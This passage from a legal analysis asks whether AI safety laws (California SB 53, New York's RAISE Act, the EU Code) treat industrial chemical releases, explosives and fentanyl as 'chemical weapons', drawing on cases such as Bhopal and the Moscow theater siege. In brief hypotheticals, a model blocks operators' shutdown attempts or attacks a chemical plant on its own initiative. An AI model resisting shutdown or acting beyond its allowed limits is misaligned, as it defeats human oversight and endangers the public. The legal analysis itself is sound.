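The section lists many chemical warfare agents, including sarin, VX and the mustards, as well as phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which have large industrial uses. Chlorine is not on the list, but the list is expressly open-ended. It covers "weaponized" agents, meaning those that someone has prepared for dissemination. Chlorine could therefore arguably qualify if it were used in a bomb, but it would not qualify while still in its owner's tank.

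Subdivision (b) treats the intentional release of a dangerous chemical generally used in industry or commerce as use of a weapon of mass destruction if two conditions are met. The person must knowingly use the chemical with intent to cause harm, and the use must put people or animals at risk of serious injury, illness or death, or endanger the environment. There is no minimum number of victims. Subdivision (c) protects lawful industrial, agricultural and commercial uses.

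A lawyer could argue that SB 53 covers the deliberate release of a toxic industrial chemical because California already treats such a release as the use of a weapon of mass destruction. SB 53 is about catastrophes, and its phrase "chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapon" is a familiar label for weapons of mass destruction. It would be strange for the state to punish a person for the release as use of a weapon, but not count a model's expert help with it as help with a weapon.

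The opposing lawyer would argue that the legislature would not have needed to list the release of an industrial chemical separately if it were simply a way of using a chemical weapon. The findings in Public.Law's *Penal Code section 11416* make the same division, referring to "chemical, biological, nuclear, or radiological weapons, as well as" industrial or commercial chemicals used as weapons. The quoted list of weapons is very close to the phrase in SB 53, and the findings place industrial chemicals outside that list. On this argument, the legislature knew how to include industrial chemicals but did not do so in SB 53.

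The second argument fits the wording better, but legislatures often list overlapping things to avoid leaving gaps. Section 11417 also limits its definitions to its own article and defines "chemical warfare agents", a term SB 53 does not use. A court could reasonably decide that the Penal Code shows how seriously California takes such releases but does not settle what "chemical weapon" means in an AI law. Coverage is the better result where the attacker wanted the gas to reach people, but a developer could contest it in good faith.

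Like California, the UK government separates the two. Its *National Risk Register* (2023) lists CBRN attacks and "malicious attack on chemicals infrastructure" as separate risks, though both come under terrorism. A large accidental release of toxic chemicals is in a different section, on accidents and systems failures. This is some evidence that specialists do not automatically think of an attack on a plant as a CBRN attack, but it is weak evidence about the law. The government sorts the risks so that emergency services can plan for them, and it acknowledges that several could fit under more than one theme.

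SB 1047's residual clause on other grave harms would have made the dispute less important. The dispute hardly arises under the EU Code, because a deliberate release that poisons people is a chemical attack, and the Code lists "release" among the activities a model might make easier. Signatories are also to interpret the Code in light of its purpose, and to resolve doubts about its list of risks by considering how likely and severe the harm is. A provider would struggle to use either rule to exclude an attack on a chlorine tanker.

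### Accidents and the Bhopal test

On the night of December 2, 1984, methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, leaked from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The leak killed several thousand people within days, and many estimates of the eventual toll exceed 15,000. The Indian government later counted more than 500,000 injuries and classed several thousand of them as severe and permanent. Those severe injuries alone would exceed the state acts' casualty threshold many times over.

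An accident at a chemical plant involves no chemical weapon under either reading. Union Carbide blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blamed poor maintenance and safety systems that were not working. Even sabotage would not necessarily involve a chemical weapon, because a worker who only wanted to damage the plant or its product would not have been trying to poison the city.

If a plant's engineers relied on a frontier model for maintenance advice and the advice was wrong, the weapons clause would not apply, however many people died. The clause on unsupervised conduct, which AGORA reproduces from SB 53, would not apply either. Apart from cyberattacks, it covers only conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Careless advice is normally none of these, and the list does not include negligent killing.

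The remaining clause covers a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user". If a model operating the plant's equipment blocked its operators' attempts to shut it down, a resulting leak could fall under this clause. A model that followed a mistaken instruction or misread a gauge would not have evaded anyone's control. The legislative findings in SB 53 refer to catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", but the definition covers only a few kinds of malfunction.

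Incident reporting rules draw a similar line, with a much lower threshold. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the text of the amended RAISE Act, makes loss of control of a frontier model a "critical safety incident" if it causes death or bodily injury. California's and Illinois's acts do the same. An injury to one worker would meet this definition if loss of control caused it, but thousands of deaths from a model's bad advice would not.

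That seems odd, particularly in California and Illinois, where emergency management offices receive these reports. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that Illinois put its Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security in charge of SB 315. Such an office would learn of a Bhopal-sized leak, but the AI act would not require the developer to explain its model's part in it. In the legislators' defense, factories already have their own safety laws, and a plant's owner can usually do more than a model's developer to prevent a leak.

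#### What the EU Code means by accidents

The Code requires signatories to assess risks from "enabling" CBRN "attacks or accidents". A narrow reading would cover only accidents during weapons work, such as an amateur releasing a nerve agent while trying to make it. The Code's next sentence could support this reading, because it refers to malicious actors and to "related weapons or materials", where "related" could mean related to an attack.

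A broader reading would include an industrial leak like the one in Bhopal. The sentence about malicious actors begins with "This includes", and the Code's glossary says that "including" and its other grammatical forms introduce a list that is not exhaustive. The examples therefore do not limit the words before them, and a leak of poisonous gas is a chemical accident in the ordinary sense. The drafters also probably would not have added "accidents" if they were thinking only of people with bad intentions.

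Even so, not every mistake by a model would count as a systemic risk, which must be specific to the most advanced models. Any chatbot can give bad maintenance advice, so a provider could argue that this risk doesn't qualify. That argument is weaker for a model so capable that hundreds of plants let it run their equipment, because one fault could cause leaks at many sites and no plant would have trusted a weaker model with the job.

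The Code's first appendix also mentions "major accidents", as an example of the risks that signatories must consider when they list possible systemic risks. Signatories then examine the nature and sources of each listed risk to decide whether it is systemic. They skip this step for CBRN accidents, which belong to a category they must always identify. So a provider that thinks an industrial leak is not a CBRN accident must still consider it as a possible major accident, but may stop there if it concludes that the risk is not systemic.

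### Cyberattacks on chemical plants

An attacker could also cause a release by hacking a plant's control systems remotely. The cyberattack clause in the current state acts applies only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". The clause would cover a model that attacked a plant on its own initiative, whether or not the escaping gas counted as a weapon.

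If a human hacker directed the attack with a model's advice, the cyberattack clause would not apply. A lawyer would have to argue under the weapons clause that the model gave expert-level assistance in releasing a chemical weapon. The expertise could be in computing rather than chemistry, since the clause does not specify a field. But the argument would still depend on treating the chemicals in a plant's own tanks as a weapon.

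Many attacks may fall between these cases. If a hacker chooses a plant, gives an AI agent the task and leaves it to run overnight, the clause arguably applies, because the hacker set the goal but did not supervise the work. The clause would be harder to apply if the hacker checked in every hour and approved each important step.

SB 1047's clause on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure would have covered a model that carried out an attack itself or gave a human attacker precise instructions. A large chemical plant would probably have counted as critical infrastructure. The later acts are narrower on this point, although an attack by a person with a capable model's help seems at least as likely as one by a model acting alone.

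The EU Code lists "cyber offence" as a separate risk category, which applies whether a human or a model directs the attack. The category refers to "large-scale sophisticated" attacks, including those on critical infrastructure. A provider might dispute whether breaking into one plant is large-scale, but winning that dispute would help it little because a deliberate poisoning would still be a chemical attack under the CBRN category.

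### Verdicts

The table covers cases where the harm is large enough, and the model's help good enough, to meet each instrument's other conditions. "Clear" means the result is the same whichever reading of "chemical weapon" a court adopts.

| Situation | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, amended RAISE Act and SB 315 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial chemical made into a weapon | Clear | Clear | Clear |
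| Deliberate release from a plant or tanker, to poison people | Arguable as a weapon; stronger as another grave harm | Arguable | Clear |
| Attack on a plant for another reason, with a foreseeable release | Arguable, mainly as another grave harm | Arguable, but weak | Arguable as a CBRN attack or accident |
| Industrial accident like Bhopal | Arguable, only as another grave harm | Outside, unless the model evaded control | Arguable as a CBRN accident; signatories must at least consider major accidents |
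| Human-directed cyberattack that releases a chemical to poison people | Clear, if the plant is critical infrastructure and the model gave precise instructions | Arguable, only as release of a weapon | Clear |
| Cyberattack by a model without human oversight | Clear, if the plant is critical infrastructure | Clear | Clear if large-scale; otherwise arguable |

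## Whether explosives are covered

*Title 18* of the U.S. Code, which contains most federal crimes, defines an explosive as a chemical compound, mixture or device whose primary or common purpose is "to function by explosion". Because this definition refers to chemicals, a newcomer to the AI acts could reasonably suppose that explosive weapons are chemical weapons. Explosives are easy to exclude under the ordinary-meaning reading, but harder to exclude under the purpose reading.

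### Toxicity and blast

A chemical weapon harms people by poisoning them, while an explosive harms them through blast, heat and flying fragments, whether or not its ingredients are toxic. The OPCW's plain-language guide describes a chemical weapon as "a chemical used to cause intentional death or harm through its toxic properties". The Convention likewise covers only munitions meant to harm through toxic properties. An ordinary artillery shell is therefore not a chemical weapon, and countries that joined the Convention kept their ordinary shells.

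Few English speakers would call a hand grenade a chemical weapon, but *Chemical Weapons in the Asia-Pacific*, a history and forecast, uses a broader term, "weaponized chemicals", that includes gunpowder, explosives and napalm.

The purpose reading has a problem because many explosives are also poisonous. TNT sickened munitions workers in the First World War and killed some. The Convention sets no minimum potency for a toxic chemical, so TNT qualifies. An army may still fill shells with TNT under the exception for military purposes that do not depend on toxicity. A terrorist has no such purpose, especially under the U.S. Code's narrower version of that exception. Read literally, then, the definition makes a terrorist's TNT a chemical weapon, because it is a toxic chemical held for no permitted purpose.

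Almost nobody reads the definition that way, and the history of another federal crime helps explain why. In 1998, when Congress made chemical weapons a separate crime, it also removed them from the existing offense of using a weapon of mass destruction, which covered bombs. It put them back in 2004. If a terrorist's TNT were a chemical weapon, that offense would have excluded many ordinary bombs for those six years, even though Congress wrote it partly to punish bombers. On the better reading, the purpose test depends on whether someone wants to use a chemical's toxicity, and a bomber normally does not.

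### Oklahoma City and Beirut

On April 19, 1995, Timothy McVeigh set off a truck bomb outside a federal building in Oklahoma City, killing 168 people and injuring several hundred. The main ingredient was ammonium nitrate, a common fertilizer, but the victims died from the blast and the collapse of the building. If a frontier model had given McVeigh expert-level help, the weapons clause in the current state acts would not have applied, even though the deaths alone were more than three times the acts' threshold.

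The explosion in the port of Beirut on August 4, 2020, falls even further outside the clause. A fire reached about 2,750 tons of ammonium nitrate that had been stored in a warehouse for years. The explosion killed more than 200 people and injured thousands, and the World Bank estimated the physical damage at $3.8 billion to $4.6 billion. It exceeded both the casualty and property thresholds. It also released poisonous gases, but nobody is known to have intended any of it, so there was no weapon of any kind. Adding the word "explosive" to the state acts would cover the Oklahoma City bombing but not the Beirut explosion.

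### Fire, and bombs that carry poison

Incendiary weapons, such as napalm, burn people and property. Their smoke can also be poisonous, but EUNPDC, a European network of arms control institutes, distinguishes them from chemical weapons because their toxicity is only a secondary effect. By that reasoning, the state acts do not cover a firebomb for the same reason they do not cover a truck bomb.

White phosphorus is harder to classify. Armies use it to make smoke, light up battlefields and start fires, but it is also toxic. After American forces used it in Fallujah, Iraq, in 2004, an OPCW spokesman said that the Convention allows military uses that do not rely on its toxicity but prohibits using that toxicity as a weapon. Whether a use is prohibited therefore depends on which effect the user wants, which an AI developer would seldom know.

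A bomb that spreads a toxic chemical, such as the chlorine bombs used in Iraq, is a chemical weapon on both readings. The explosive is part of the weapon, because the Convention covers devices designed to release toxic chemicals. A model that helped only with the explosive would therefore have helped create a chemical weapon, even if the user never mentioned poison. But the acts require a foreseeable risk, and the developer could argue that it could not have foreseen this one from a conversation about explosives.

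A bomb containing poison can count as a chemical weapon even if the poison hurts no one. The 1993 World Trade Center bombing killed six people and injured more than a thousand. At sentencing, the judge said the bombers had put cyanide in the device, but the researcher John Parachini later examined that claim and found no good evidence for it. If the judge had been right, the device would have been a chemical weapon, and every serious injury from the blast would have counted toward the threshold. Without the cyanide, none would have counted even though the number of victims would be the same, which is a strange result for laws about the scale of harm.

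### Weapons of mass destruction

Federal law has several definitions of "weapon of mass destruction," and only some of them include bombs. People often use the term interchangeably with CBRN.

Section 2332a of Title 18 of the U.S. Code makes it a crime to use a weapon of mass destruction, which it defines as any "destructive device", any weapon designed or intended to kill or seriously injure through toxic or poisonous chemicals, any weapon involving a biological agent or toxin, or any weapon designed to release dangerous radiation. The chemical part read "poison gas" until Congress adopted the present wording in 1996.

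Section 921 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code defines a destructive device to include any "explosive, incendiary, or poison gas" bomb, grenade or mine, along with certain rockets and missiles. It excludes devices that were not designed or redesigned as weapons, such as quarry charges, so it also doesn't cover the ammonium nitrate that exploded in a Beirut warehouse in 2020.

The federal crime of using a weapon of mass destruction, section 2332a, has no minimum number of victims, and a single grenade counts as such a weapon. Prosecutors used section 2332a against McVeigh and later against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev for the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people.

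The other definition is in section 2302 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code, which covers war and national defense. It defines a weapon of mass destruction as one intended or able to kill or seriously injure "a significant number of people" through toxic chemicals, a disease organism or radiation, and it leaves out explosives. Congress enacted this definition in September 1996, five months after it had revised section 2332a, and used nearly the same words for chemicals in both, so it plainly knew about the wider definition. Section 2332a punishes attackers, while section 2302 belongs to a chapter on preparing for attacks that might overwhelm ordinary emergency services.

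| Example | Chemical weapon (18 U.S.C. 229F) | Weapon of mass destruction (18 U.S.C. 2332a) | Weapon of mass destruction (50 U.S.C. 2302) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarin released in a subway | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chlorine bomb in a crowd | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Truck bomb, as in Oklahoma City | No | Yes | No |
| Firebomb | No | Yes | No |
| Accidental explosion, as in Beirut | No | No | No |

The text of SB 53 does not support reading its CBRN phrase as shorthand for weapons of mass destruction, a term that includes bombs under federal criminal law. The state acts do not use the term "weapon of mass destruction", and their four adjectives match section 2302 much better than section 2332a. Congress has also named explosives separately when it wanted to include them. For example, another section of Title 50 makes a Defense Department official responsible for coordinating help with threats from nuclear,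 radiological, biological and chemical weapons "or high-yield explosives".

### "CBRNE" in federal AI policy

Emergency planners have long added an E for explosives to CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Biden's executive order used only CBRN, but the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) brought the longer form into AI policy. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research organization, welcomed the plan's section on testing frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and the development of CBRNE weapons.

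The plan gives the testing to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed AI Safety Institute, working with agencies that specialize in cyber and CBRNE risks. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, describes this arrangement in its summary of the plan and spells out that the E stands for explosives. But when the group describes what experts fear from frontier models, it mentions only new biological or chemical threats. The White House may also have borrowed a familiar label from emergency planning without meaning to change much.

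The plan does not bind developers. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* classifies it as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector, and Bullock wrote that its value would depend on later executive orders and agency action. Six months after the plan's release, the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee (2026) was still asking how Congress could support the plan's "policy recommendations" in a briefing for a hearing with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser.

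The Action Plan has had some effect through contracts. In May 2026, CAISI agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before and after release, building on earlier partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to CIO Dive, a trade publication, the updated terms include directives from the Action Plan. The government's tests may therefore cover explosives, but only for models whose developers have agreed to testing.

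Executive Order 14409, signed the next month, covers only cyber risks. DLA Piper's *"Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security" Executive Order* (2026) reports calls for Congress to write standards for advanced AI into law, including for CBRNE, and suggests that similar arrangements could follow in that field. Such a statute could give the E (explosives) legal force, but a planning document cannot do that or change the wording of a state act.

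If anything, the plan supports a developer's argument that SB 53 does not cover explosives. California's legislators kept the shorter list when they finished the bill in September 2025, about two months after the White House had published the longer one.

### Other ways into the AI laws

An AI law might still cover a bombing under a provision other than the one on CBRN weapons. Executive Order 14110 allowed for this because it included its CBRN clause only as an example of a serious risk to security or public safety.

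#### SB 1047's catch-all

SB 1047's catch-all clause on other grave harms would probably have covered an attack like the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168 people and so caused mass casualties by any definition.

A developer's better defense would have been the exclusion for public information in the California Legislature's bill, because people have published a great deal about explosives. The developer could also have invoked the rule that general words at the end of a list cover only things similar to those before them. That argument would have been weaker because the bill's list also included cyberattacks and crimes committed by a model. Those have little in common with a nerve agent except how much damage they can do, and the clause's own test is "comparable severity".

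SB 53 and the measures copied from it dropped the clause, so they cover a bombing only if it fits one of the three kinds of AI model conduct they list.

#### Crimes by a model

The clause most likely to cover explosives appears in both SB 53 and the New York State Senate's amended act. It covers murder, assault and other crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight or intervention. The clause doesn't depend on the kind of weapon, so it could apply if an AI agent caused a fatal explosion at a fuel depot on its own initiative.

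The provision is much harder to apply when a person builds the bomb and a chatbot gives advice. Although nobody at the company was watching the conversation, the bomber took part in it and decided what to ask, what to build and whether to set off the bomb, which is human intervention by any normal standard. A lawyer could point out that a human adviser in the chatbot's place might have committed murder, because someone who knowingly helps a murderer is usually guilty of murder too. But it is unclear whether a chatbot can "knowingly" help anyone.

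A lawyer could more easily have argued under SB 1047 that a chatbot's advice was covered. The bill required only that human oversight be "limited," and it expressly included "the solicitation or aiding and abetting" of a crime. An unmonitored chatbot that coached a bomber might have met both conditions. Later drafters removed the words about aiding and abetting and required that there be no meaningful oversight, so it is difficult to argue that they wanted to cover advice.

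#### The EU Code

The EU Code's list of risks that signatories must always assess does not mention explosives. However, an appendix on the sources of systemic risks lists CBRN capabilities "and other such weapon acquisition or proliferation capabilities". "Such" could refer to weapons in general or only to weapons comparable with CBRN ones. The narrower reading is more natural, partly because people seldom speak of the proliferation of ordinary bombs.

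The answer may not matter much, because the appendix is expressly incomplete and signatories must look for risks beyond the fixed list. Samwald and colleagues describe a process in which a provider starts with broad types of risk, including risks to safety and public security, and takes account of serious incidents and near misses involving its own and similar models. The provider then keeps only the risks that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk.

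Help with explosives easily passes the first stage but may fail the second, because the risk is not specific to advanced models if much weaker ones can give the same advice. A provider would find the risk harder to dismiss if its model could guide a beginner through problems that earlier models got wrong. So a signatory has to consider explosives but may be able to exclude them if it gives reasons, which it cannot do with chemical weapons.

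The *European CBRNE glossary* (2020), a technical standard for emergency responders, officials, industry and researchers, covers explosives, the "E" in its title. The European standards body CEN prepared it at the request of the European Commission, which published the Code five years later. Because the Code's drafters had the longer term available, "CBRN" in the Code is harder to read as a careless way of writing "CBRNE".

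The Beirut explosion did not involve AI, but a similar accident that did might be covered by the Code's references to accidents, because the EU's main law on industrial accidents, the Seveso III Directive, counts a major explosion of dangerous substances as a major accident. An accidental explosion could therefore be relevant to a provider's assessment if its model managed chemical warehouses, even though a bomb would not be.

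### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

Investigators have reported chatbot use before at least two explosions in the United States. On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, an active-duty soldier, fatally shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it, including to ask about explosives. OpenAI responded that the chatbot had given him information already available on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activities.

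On May 17, 2025, Guy Edward Bartkus bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The blast killed him and injured four other people. According to federal investigators, records from an AI chat program showed that he had used it to research explosives. The investigators' account does not establish how much the chatbot added to what he could have found or worked out himself.

No AI act was in force at the time, and the current state acts would not have applied to either case. The injuries were far below the threshold, both men directed events themselves, and OpenAI's account of the Las Vegas conversations would support the exclusion for public information. The type of weapon alone would have ruled out both cases. Even if the Palm Springs bomb had killed 60 people and the chatbot's advice had been expert and unavailable elsewhere, SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk would not have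 covered the attack.

The developer also would not have had to report the bomber's conversations with the AI, because a bomber who only asks questions and gets answers does not create a "critical safety incident" as the acts define one. Police might find the conversations on the bomber's devices, as they did in Las Vegas, without the company reporting anything to the state office that collects AI incident reports.

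The EU rules could work differently for a similar attack today. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes an AI system indirectly leading to a death, whatever the weapon. Whether the advice "led to" the death would be disputed. Even if it did not, signatories of the Code would have to consider what they knew of the case when they next looked for systemic risks.

### Adding explosives to the state acts

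The simplest amendment would put "explosive" after "nuclear" in the weapons clause, but this could also cover the manufacture of lawful bombs and shells. If an arms manufacturer used a frontier model to design artillery shells for an allied government, the model would be giving expert-level assistance in creating an explosive weapon, and the shells might well kill more than 50 people. The acts exclude "lawful activity of the federal government", but that exclusion does not obviously cover a private company's sales to another country. Chemical weapons raise this problem far less often, since nearly every country has agreed not to have any.

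A second, weaker reason for leaving explosives out is that the amendment might achieve little. People built bombs for more than a century without chatbots, and the exclusion for public information would exempt much of what a model could provide. Congress has also dealt with explosives through other laws, including a ban on teaching bomb-making with criminal intent. But the public-information exclusion applies to poisons as well, and it would not protect a developer whose model diagnosed one person's failed attempts to build a bomb.

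One argument for covering explosives is that the acts measure harm by deaths, injuries and property losses, and explosives have caused many of each. When Congress tightened the law on plastic explosives in 1996, it cited the bombings of Pan Am Flight 103 and a French airliner operated by UTA in its findings. The Pan Am bombing alone killed 270 people, many times the toll of the Tokyo sarin attack. If legislators chose the number 50 to identify the worst attacks, it is hard to see why a bomb that kills 168 people should matter less than a gas that kills 51.

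Chemical weapons might still deserve separate treatment if AI helps people more with making them than with making bombs. It plausibly does, because making a nerve agent takes rarer skills than making a crude bomb. But the acts' definitions already depend on whether the model's help was expert-level and whether the information was public. Those conditions could exclude routine advice about explosives and still cover some other advice about them.

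Drafters could borrow narrower wording from federal law. The phrase "high-yield explosives", from Title 50, suggests large bombs, but the section that uses it does not define it. The detailed definition of "destructive device" leaves out commercial blasting but includes military bombs, so it would still cover the arms manufacturer. Either term would need an exception for lawful weapons work.

SB 1047's catch-all avoids most of these problems. A California court would treat a terrorist bombing on the scale of Oklahoma City as a grave harm to public safety, but not a lawful sale of shells to an ally. The clause is vague, though, so a developer would have to infer that it should plan for explosives too.

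## Whether drugs such as fentanyl are covered

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid that American doctors have prescribed for pain since 1968, and illegal versions of it kill far more people than any chemical attack has. About 42,000 people in the United States died from synthetic opioids in the twelve months to April 2025, most of them from fentanyl, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Jacobson, 2025). At that rate, deaths pass the state acts' threshold of 50 in less than half a day.

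Whether an AI law covers fentanyl depends on what someone does with it. The state acts probably do not cover traffickers selling it to people who swallow, smoke or inject it. They can cover an attacker or a police force releasing a drug from the same family on people who have not chosen to take it.

### Drugs made for sale

Suppose a frontier model guides someone through making fentanyl to sell, and hundreds of customers die. The weapons clause covers help with "creation", so the model's help could fall under it if the fentanyl was a chemical weapon when the trafficker made it.

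In ordinary English, fentanyl is not a chemical weapon, because people call it a drug, or perhaps a poison. The answer is less obvious if the definition depends on purpose. Fentanyl is a toxic chemical, and selling it illegally is neither medicine nor research. But the Chemical Weapons Convention also permits "other peaceful purposes", and a crime can be peaceful in that sense if the criminal does not want to hurt anyone. The government's case against Carol Anne Bond depended on her wish to injure her victim. *When Is a Drug a Weapon?* (Del Terzo and Dunne, 2025) points out that dealers seldom want to injure their customers, because they make money by keeping them alive. A dealer who is reckless about overdoses is still not using the drug as a weapon.

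The best reply is that many victims do not know what they are taking, a point Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution made to Jacobson in defending the idea that fentanyl could be a weapon of mass destruction. This weakens the claim that users consent to the risk, but it does not show that the dealer meant to poison them. A dealer who adds fentanyl to stretch a supply of heroin is cheating the customers. The fentanyl would be a chemical weapon on the purpose reading if the dealer added it to kill them.

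The word "release" also fits drug dealing badly. Del Terzo and Dunne contrast sarin, which an attacker releases into a subway, with pills that a dealer sells to willing buyers. A glossary from FEMA, the federal disaster agency, gives some support to a broader reading, because its definition of "mode of release" includes injection and ingestion. But FEMA wrote the glossary for people who respond to chemical incidents, and it would be odd to call a user's own injection the release of a weapon.

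Even if fentanyl were a weapon, the deaths would have to come from a single incident to count, but they come from millions of separate sales, each of a quantity meant for one person. Del Terzo and Dunne compare fentanyl to handguns, which contribute to many killings every year but are not weapons of mass destruction. A lawyer could reply that the whole overdose crisis might be one incident, because FEMA defines "incident" broadly enough to include public health emergencies, but then the word "single" would exclude almost nothing.

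One contaminated batch is a harder case. In Buenos Aires in 2022, 20 people died and 70 were hospitalized after taking cocaine that contained carfentanil, a much stronger relative of fentanyl, according to the research review *The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs*. If every hospital case was a serious injury, the 90 victims would exceed the threshold, and a court could reasonably treat one batch as one incident. The acts would still apply only if the batch was a weapon. Under the purpose reading, that depends on whether somebody added the carfentanil to poison people.

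#### Controlled substances in the AI laws

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, as AGORA reproduces it, does not mention controlled substances, the legal term for restricted drugs such as fentanyl. Its clause on crimes by unsupervised models includes no drug offenses, so an AI agent that ran an illegal online pharmacy on its own would not meet the clause just by selling drugs. New York and Illinois copied the whole definition, including this clause.

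The clause covers murder, and a prosecutor might argue that a fatal sale qualifies. Brookings' *Will designating fentanyl as a WMD misfire?* notes that various states allow homicide charges against someone who distributes a lethal dose. But not every homicide is murder, and 51 fatal sales to 51 customers would probably count as 51 separate incidents rather than one. Developers may well refuse to help make drugs anyway, but the definition of catastrophic risk gives them little reason to.

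### The Moscow theater siege

On the evening of October 23, 2002, more than 40 armed Chechen separatists seized the Dubrovka theater in Moscow and held over 900 people hostage. The European Court of Human Rights recounts in *Finogenov and Others v. Russia* (2011) that the separatists had explosives and that eighteen suicide bombers sat among the hostages. Early on October 26, Russian security forces released a narcotic gas into the auditorium. Once the bombers had lost consciousness, a special squad stormed the building and shot most of them.

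The operation freed more than 730 hostages, but by the end of the year investigators had counted 129 hostage deaths. They ordered further examinations of the 125 victims who had not died of bullet wounds. Survivors and relatives told the court that rescuers had left unconscious people lying on their backs, where some suffocated, and that nobody had told the hospitals what the gas was. The Russian government disputed this account and said the medical help had been adequate.

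Russia acknowledged that the gas contained compounds related to fentanyl but would not reveal which ones, according to KSL's *Lethal chemical now used as a drug haunts theater hostages*. Years later, British government scientists tested clothing from two British survivors and urine from a third, using a method that separates a sample into its components and identifies them by mass. Their paper, *Analysis of clothing and urine from Moscow theatre siege casualties* (2012), identifies a mixture of carfentanil and remifentanil, both anesthetics, but the scientists could not determine the proportions. The paper attributes 125 deaths to the aerosol combined with inadequate medical care.

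If terrorists filled a crowded theater with a drug, using a model's expert-level help, both readings of the state acts would cover it. Most people would call that a chemical attack. Under the Convention, the attackers would be covered even if they only wanted to knock people out, since a chemical that causes temporary incapacitation counts as toxic. One release in one building would also meet the single-incident requirement.

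Since 2002, it has been hard for a developer to argue that nobody could foresee 50 deaths from a chemical meant to put people to sleep, though that was perhaps arguable before. Poor medical care wouldn't give the developer much of a defense either, because a model's help can materially contribute to a death that better treatment would have prevented.

### Police use and the 2021 decision

The Russian forces were trying to end a hostage crisis, and the Convention permits the use of toxic chemicals for "law enforcement including domestic riot control". That phrase left a long-running doubt about whether police could use any toxic chemical or only mild ones such as tear gas. The word "including" suggests that riot control is just one example of what police may do. But the types and quantities of a chemical must fit the purpose, and the gas was poorly suited to a rescue because it contributed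 to the deaths of more than a tenth of the hostages.

On December 1, 2021, the Convention's member states voted 85 to 10 to adopt OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). The decision concerns drugs that act mainly on the brain and spinal cord, such as the two used in the Moscow theater. It treats aerosol use of these drugs as inconsistent with law enforcement, so police can no longer rely on the law enforcement exception for that use. It also notes that a device specifically designed to cause harm by releasing such an aerosol would be a chemical weapon.

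The states relied on their Scientific Advisory Board, which had found that these chemicals can have "a very low safety margin" as aerosols. People in the same room receive different doses and react differently to them, and police need the chemical to work fast. The decision does not restrict medical use. The states also asked the board to keep reviewing the science, since a safer drug or a better method might weaken the case for the ban.

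Russia's envoy, Alexander Shulgin, objected that the decision contradicts the Convention and does not identify the chemicals it restricts. He said there are about 10,000 of them, many with uses in agriculture and medicine, according to TASS, the Russian state news agency. The lack of a list is a minor defect, because the decision restricts only one way of using these chemicals and does not affect a hospital's supply of anesthetics. The objection that the decision contradicts the Convention is stronger, because a majority vote on what a treaty means does not amend it, and countries that voted against the decision can deny that they agreed to this reading.

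For the AI acts, the decision matters if a police force asks a model to help develop a knockout gas for hostage rescues. Under the purpose reading, the decision means that the model would be helping to create a chemical weapon. SB 53's exclusion for lawful federal activity would not cover a city police department or a foreign security service. A federal agency would have to explain how the project was lawful when the United States had voted for the decision. The ordinary-meaning reading is less likely to cover the project, since many people would hesitate to call a rescue a chemical attack, even if the rescue ended in disaster.

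#### Tear gas

Riot-control agents such as tear gas irritate the eyes and airways, and the effects normally disappear soon after exposure ends. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use them to control riots but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare.

Riot control agents such as tear gas rarely injure enough people seriously to meet the threshold in the state acts, though they can set off a deadly panic. In October 2022, Indonesian police fired tear gas in a crowded soccer stadium in Malang, and more than 130 people died, many of them in the crush at the exits. The death toll was well above the threshold, but riot control is a permitted purpose, and few people would call the tear gas a chemical weapon. Someone who released tear gas in a nightclub to start a stampede could not claim that purpose.

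### The fentanyl order

On December 15, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14367, which the Federal Register published as *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). According to its opening sentence, illicit fentanyl "is closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic". The order then designates illicit fentanyl and its "core precursor chemicals" as weapons of mass destruction. It mentions the danger that an organized group could use fentanyl in a large terrorist attack, but most of it concerns trafficking. It gives instructions to five departments:

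- The Attorney General is to pursue investigations and prosecutions of fentanyl trafficking, including longer sentences.
- The Secretaries of State and the Treasury are to act against the assets of people involved in the trade, and against financial institutions that support it.
- The Secretary of War and the Attorney General are to decide whether the military should lend resources to the Justice Department, under a statute on emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction.
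- The Secretary of War is also to add illicit fentanyl to the armed forces' directives on chemical incidents inside the United States.
- The Secretary of Homeland Security is to identify smuggling networks with the help of intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

None of this changes a statutory definition. Agencies must carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", and a White House fact sheet confirmed that it creates no new criminal statutes, according to Military.com's *DEA Signals Broader Crackdown After Trump Calls Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025). Del Terzo and Dunne observe that the order does not specify which of the several federal definitions of "weapon of mass destruction" it relies on. Some early coverage went further than the text, such as Axios' *Trump designates fentanyl a weapon of mass destruction* (2025), which reported that the order classifies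 fentanyl as a chemical weapon, when it only compares the two.

The order defines "illicit fentanyl" as fentanyl that someone makes, distributes or dispenses in violation of the Controlled Substances Act, the main federal drug statute, or possesses with intent to do so. The definition does not require intent to harm people. It also covers only fentanyl itself. The order mentions analogues, which are drugs with a similar chemical structure, only when it defines the precursors. Read literally, the order therefore does not designate carfentanil or remifentanil, the two analogues that security forces have released on a crowd.

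#### What followed in 2026

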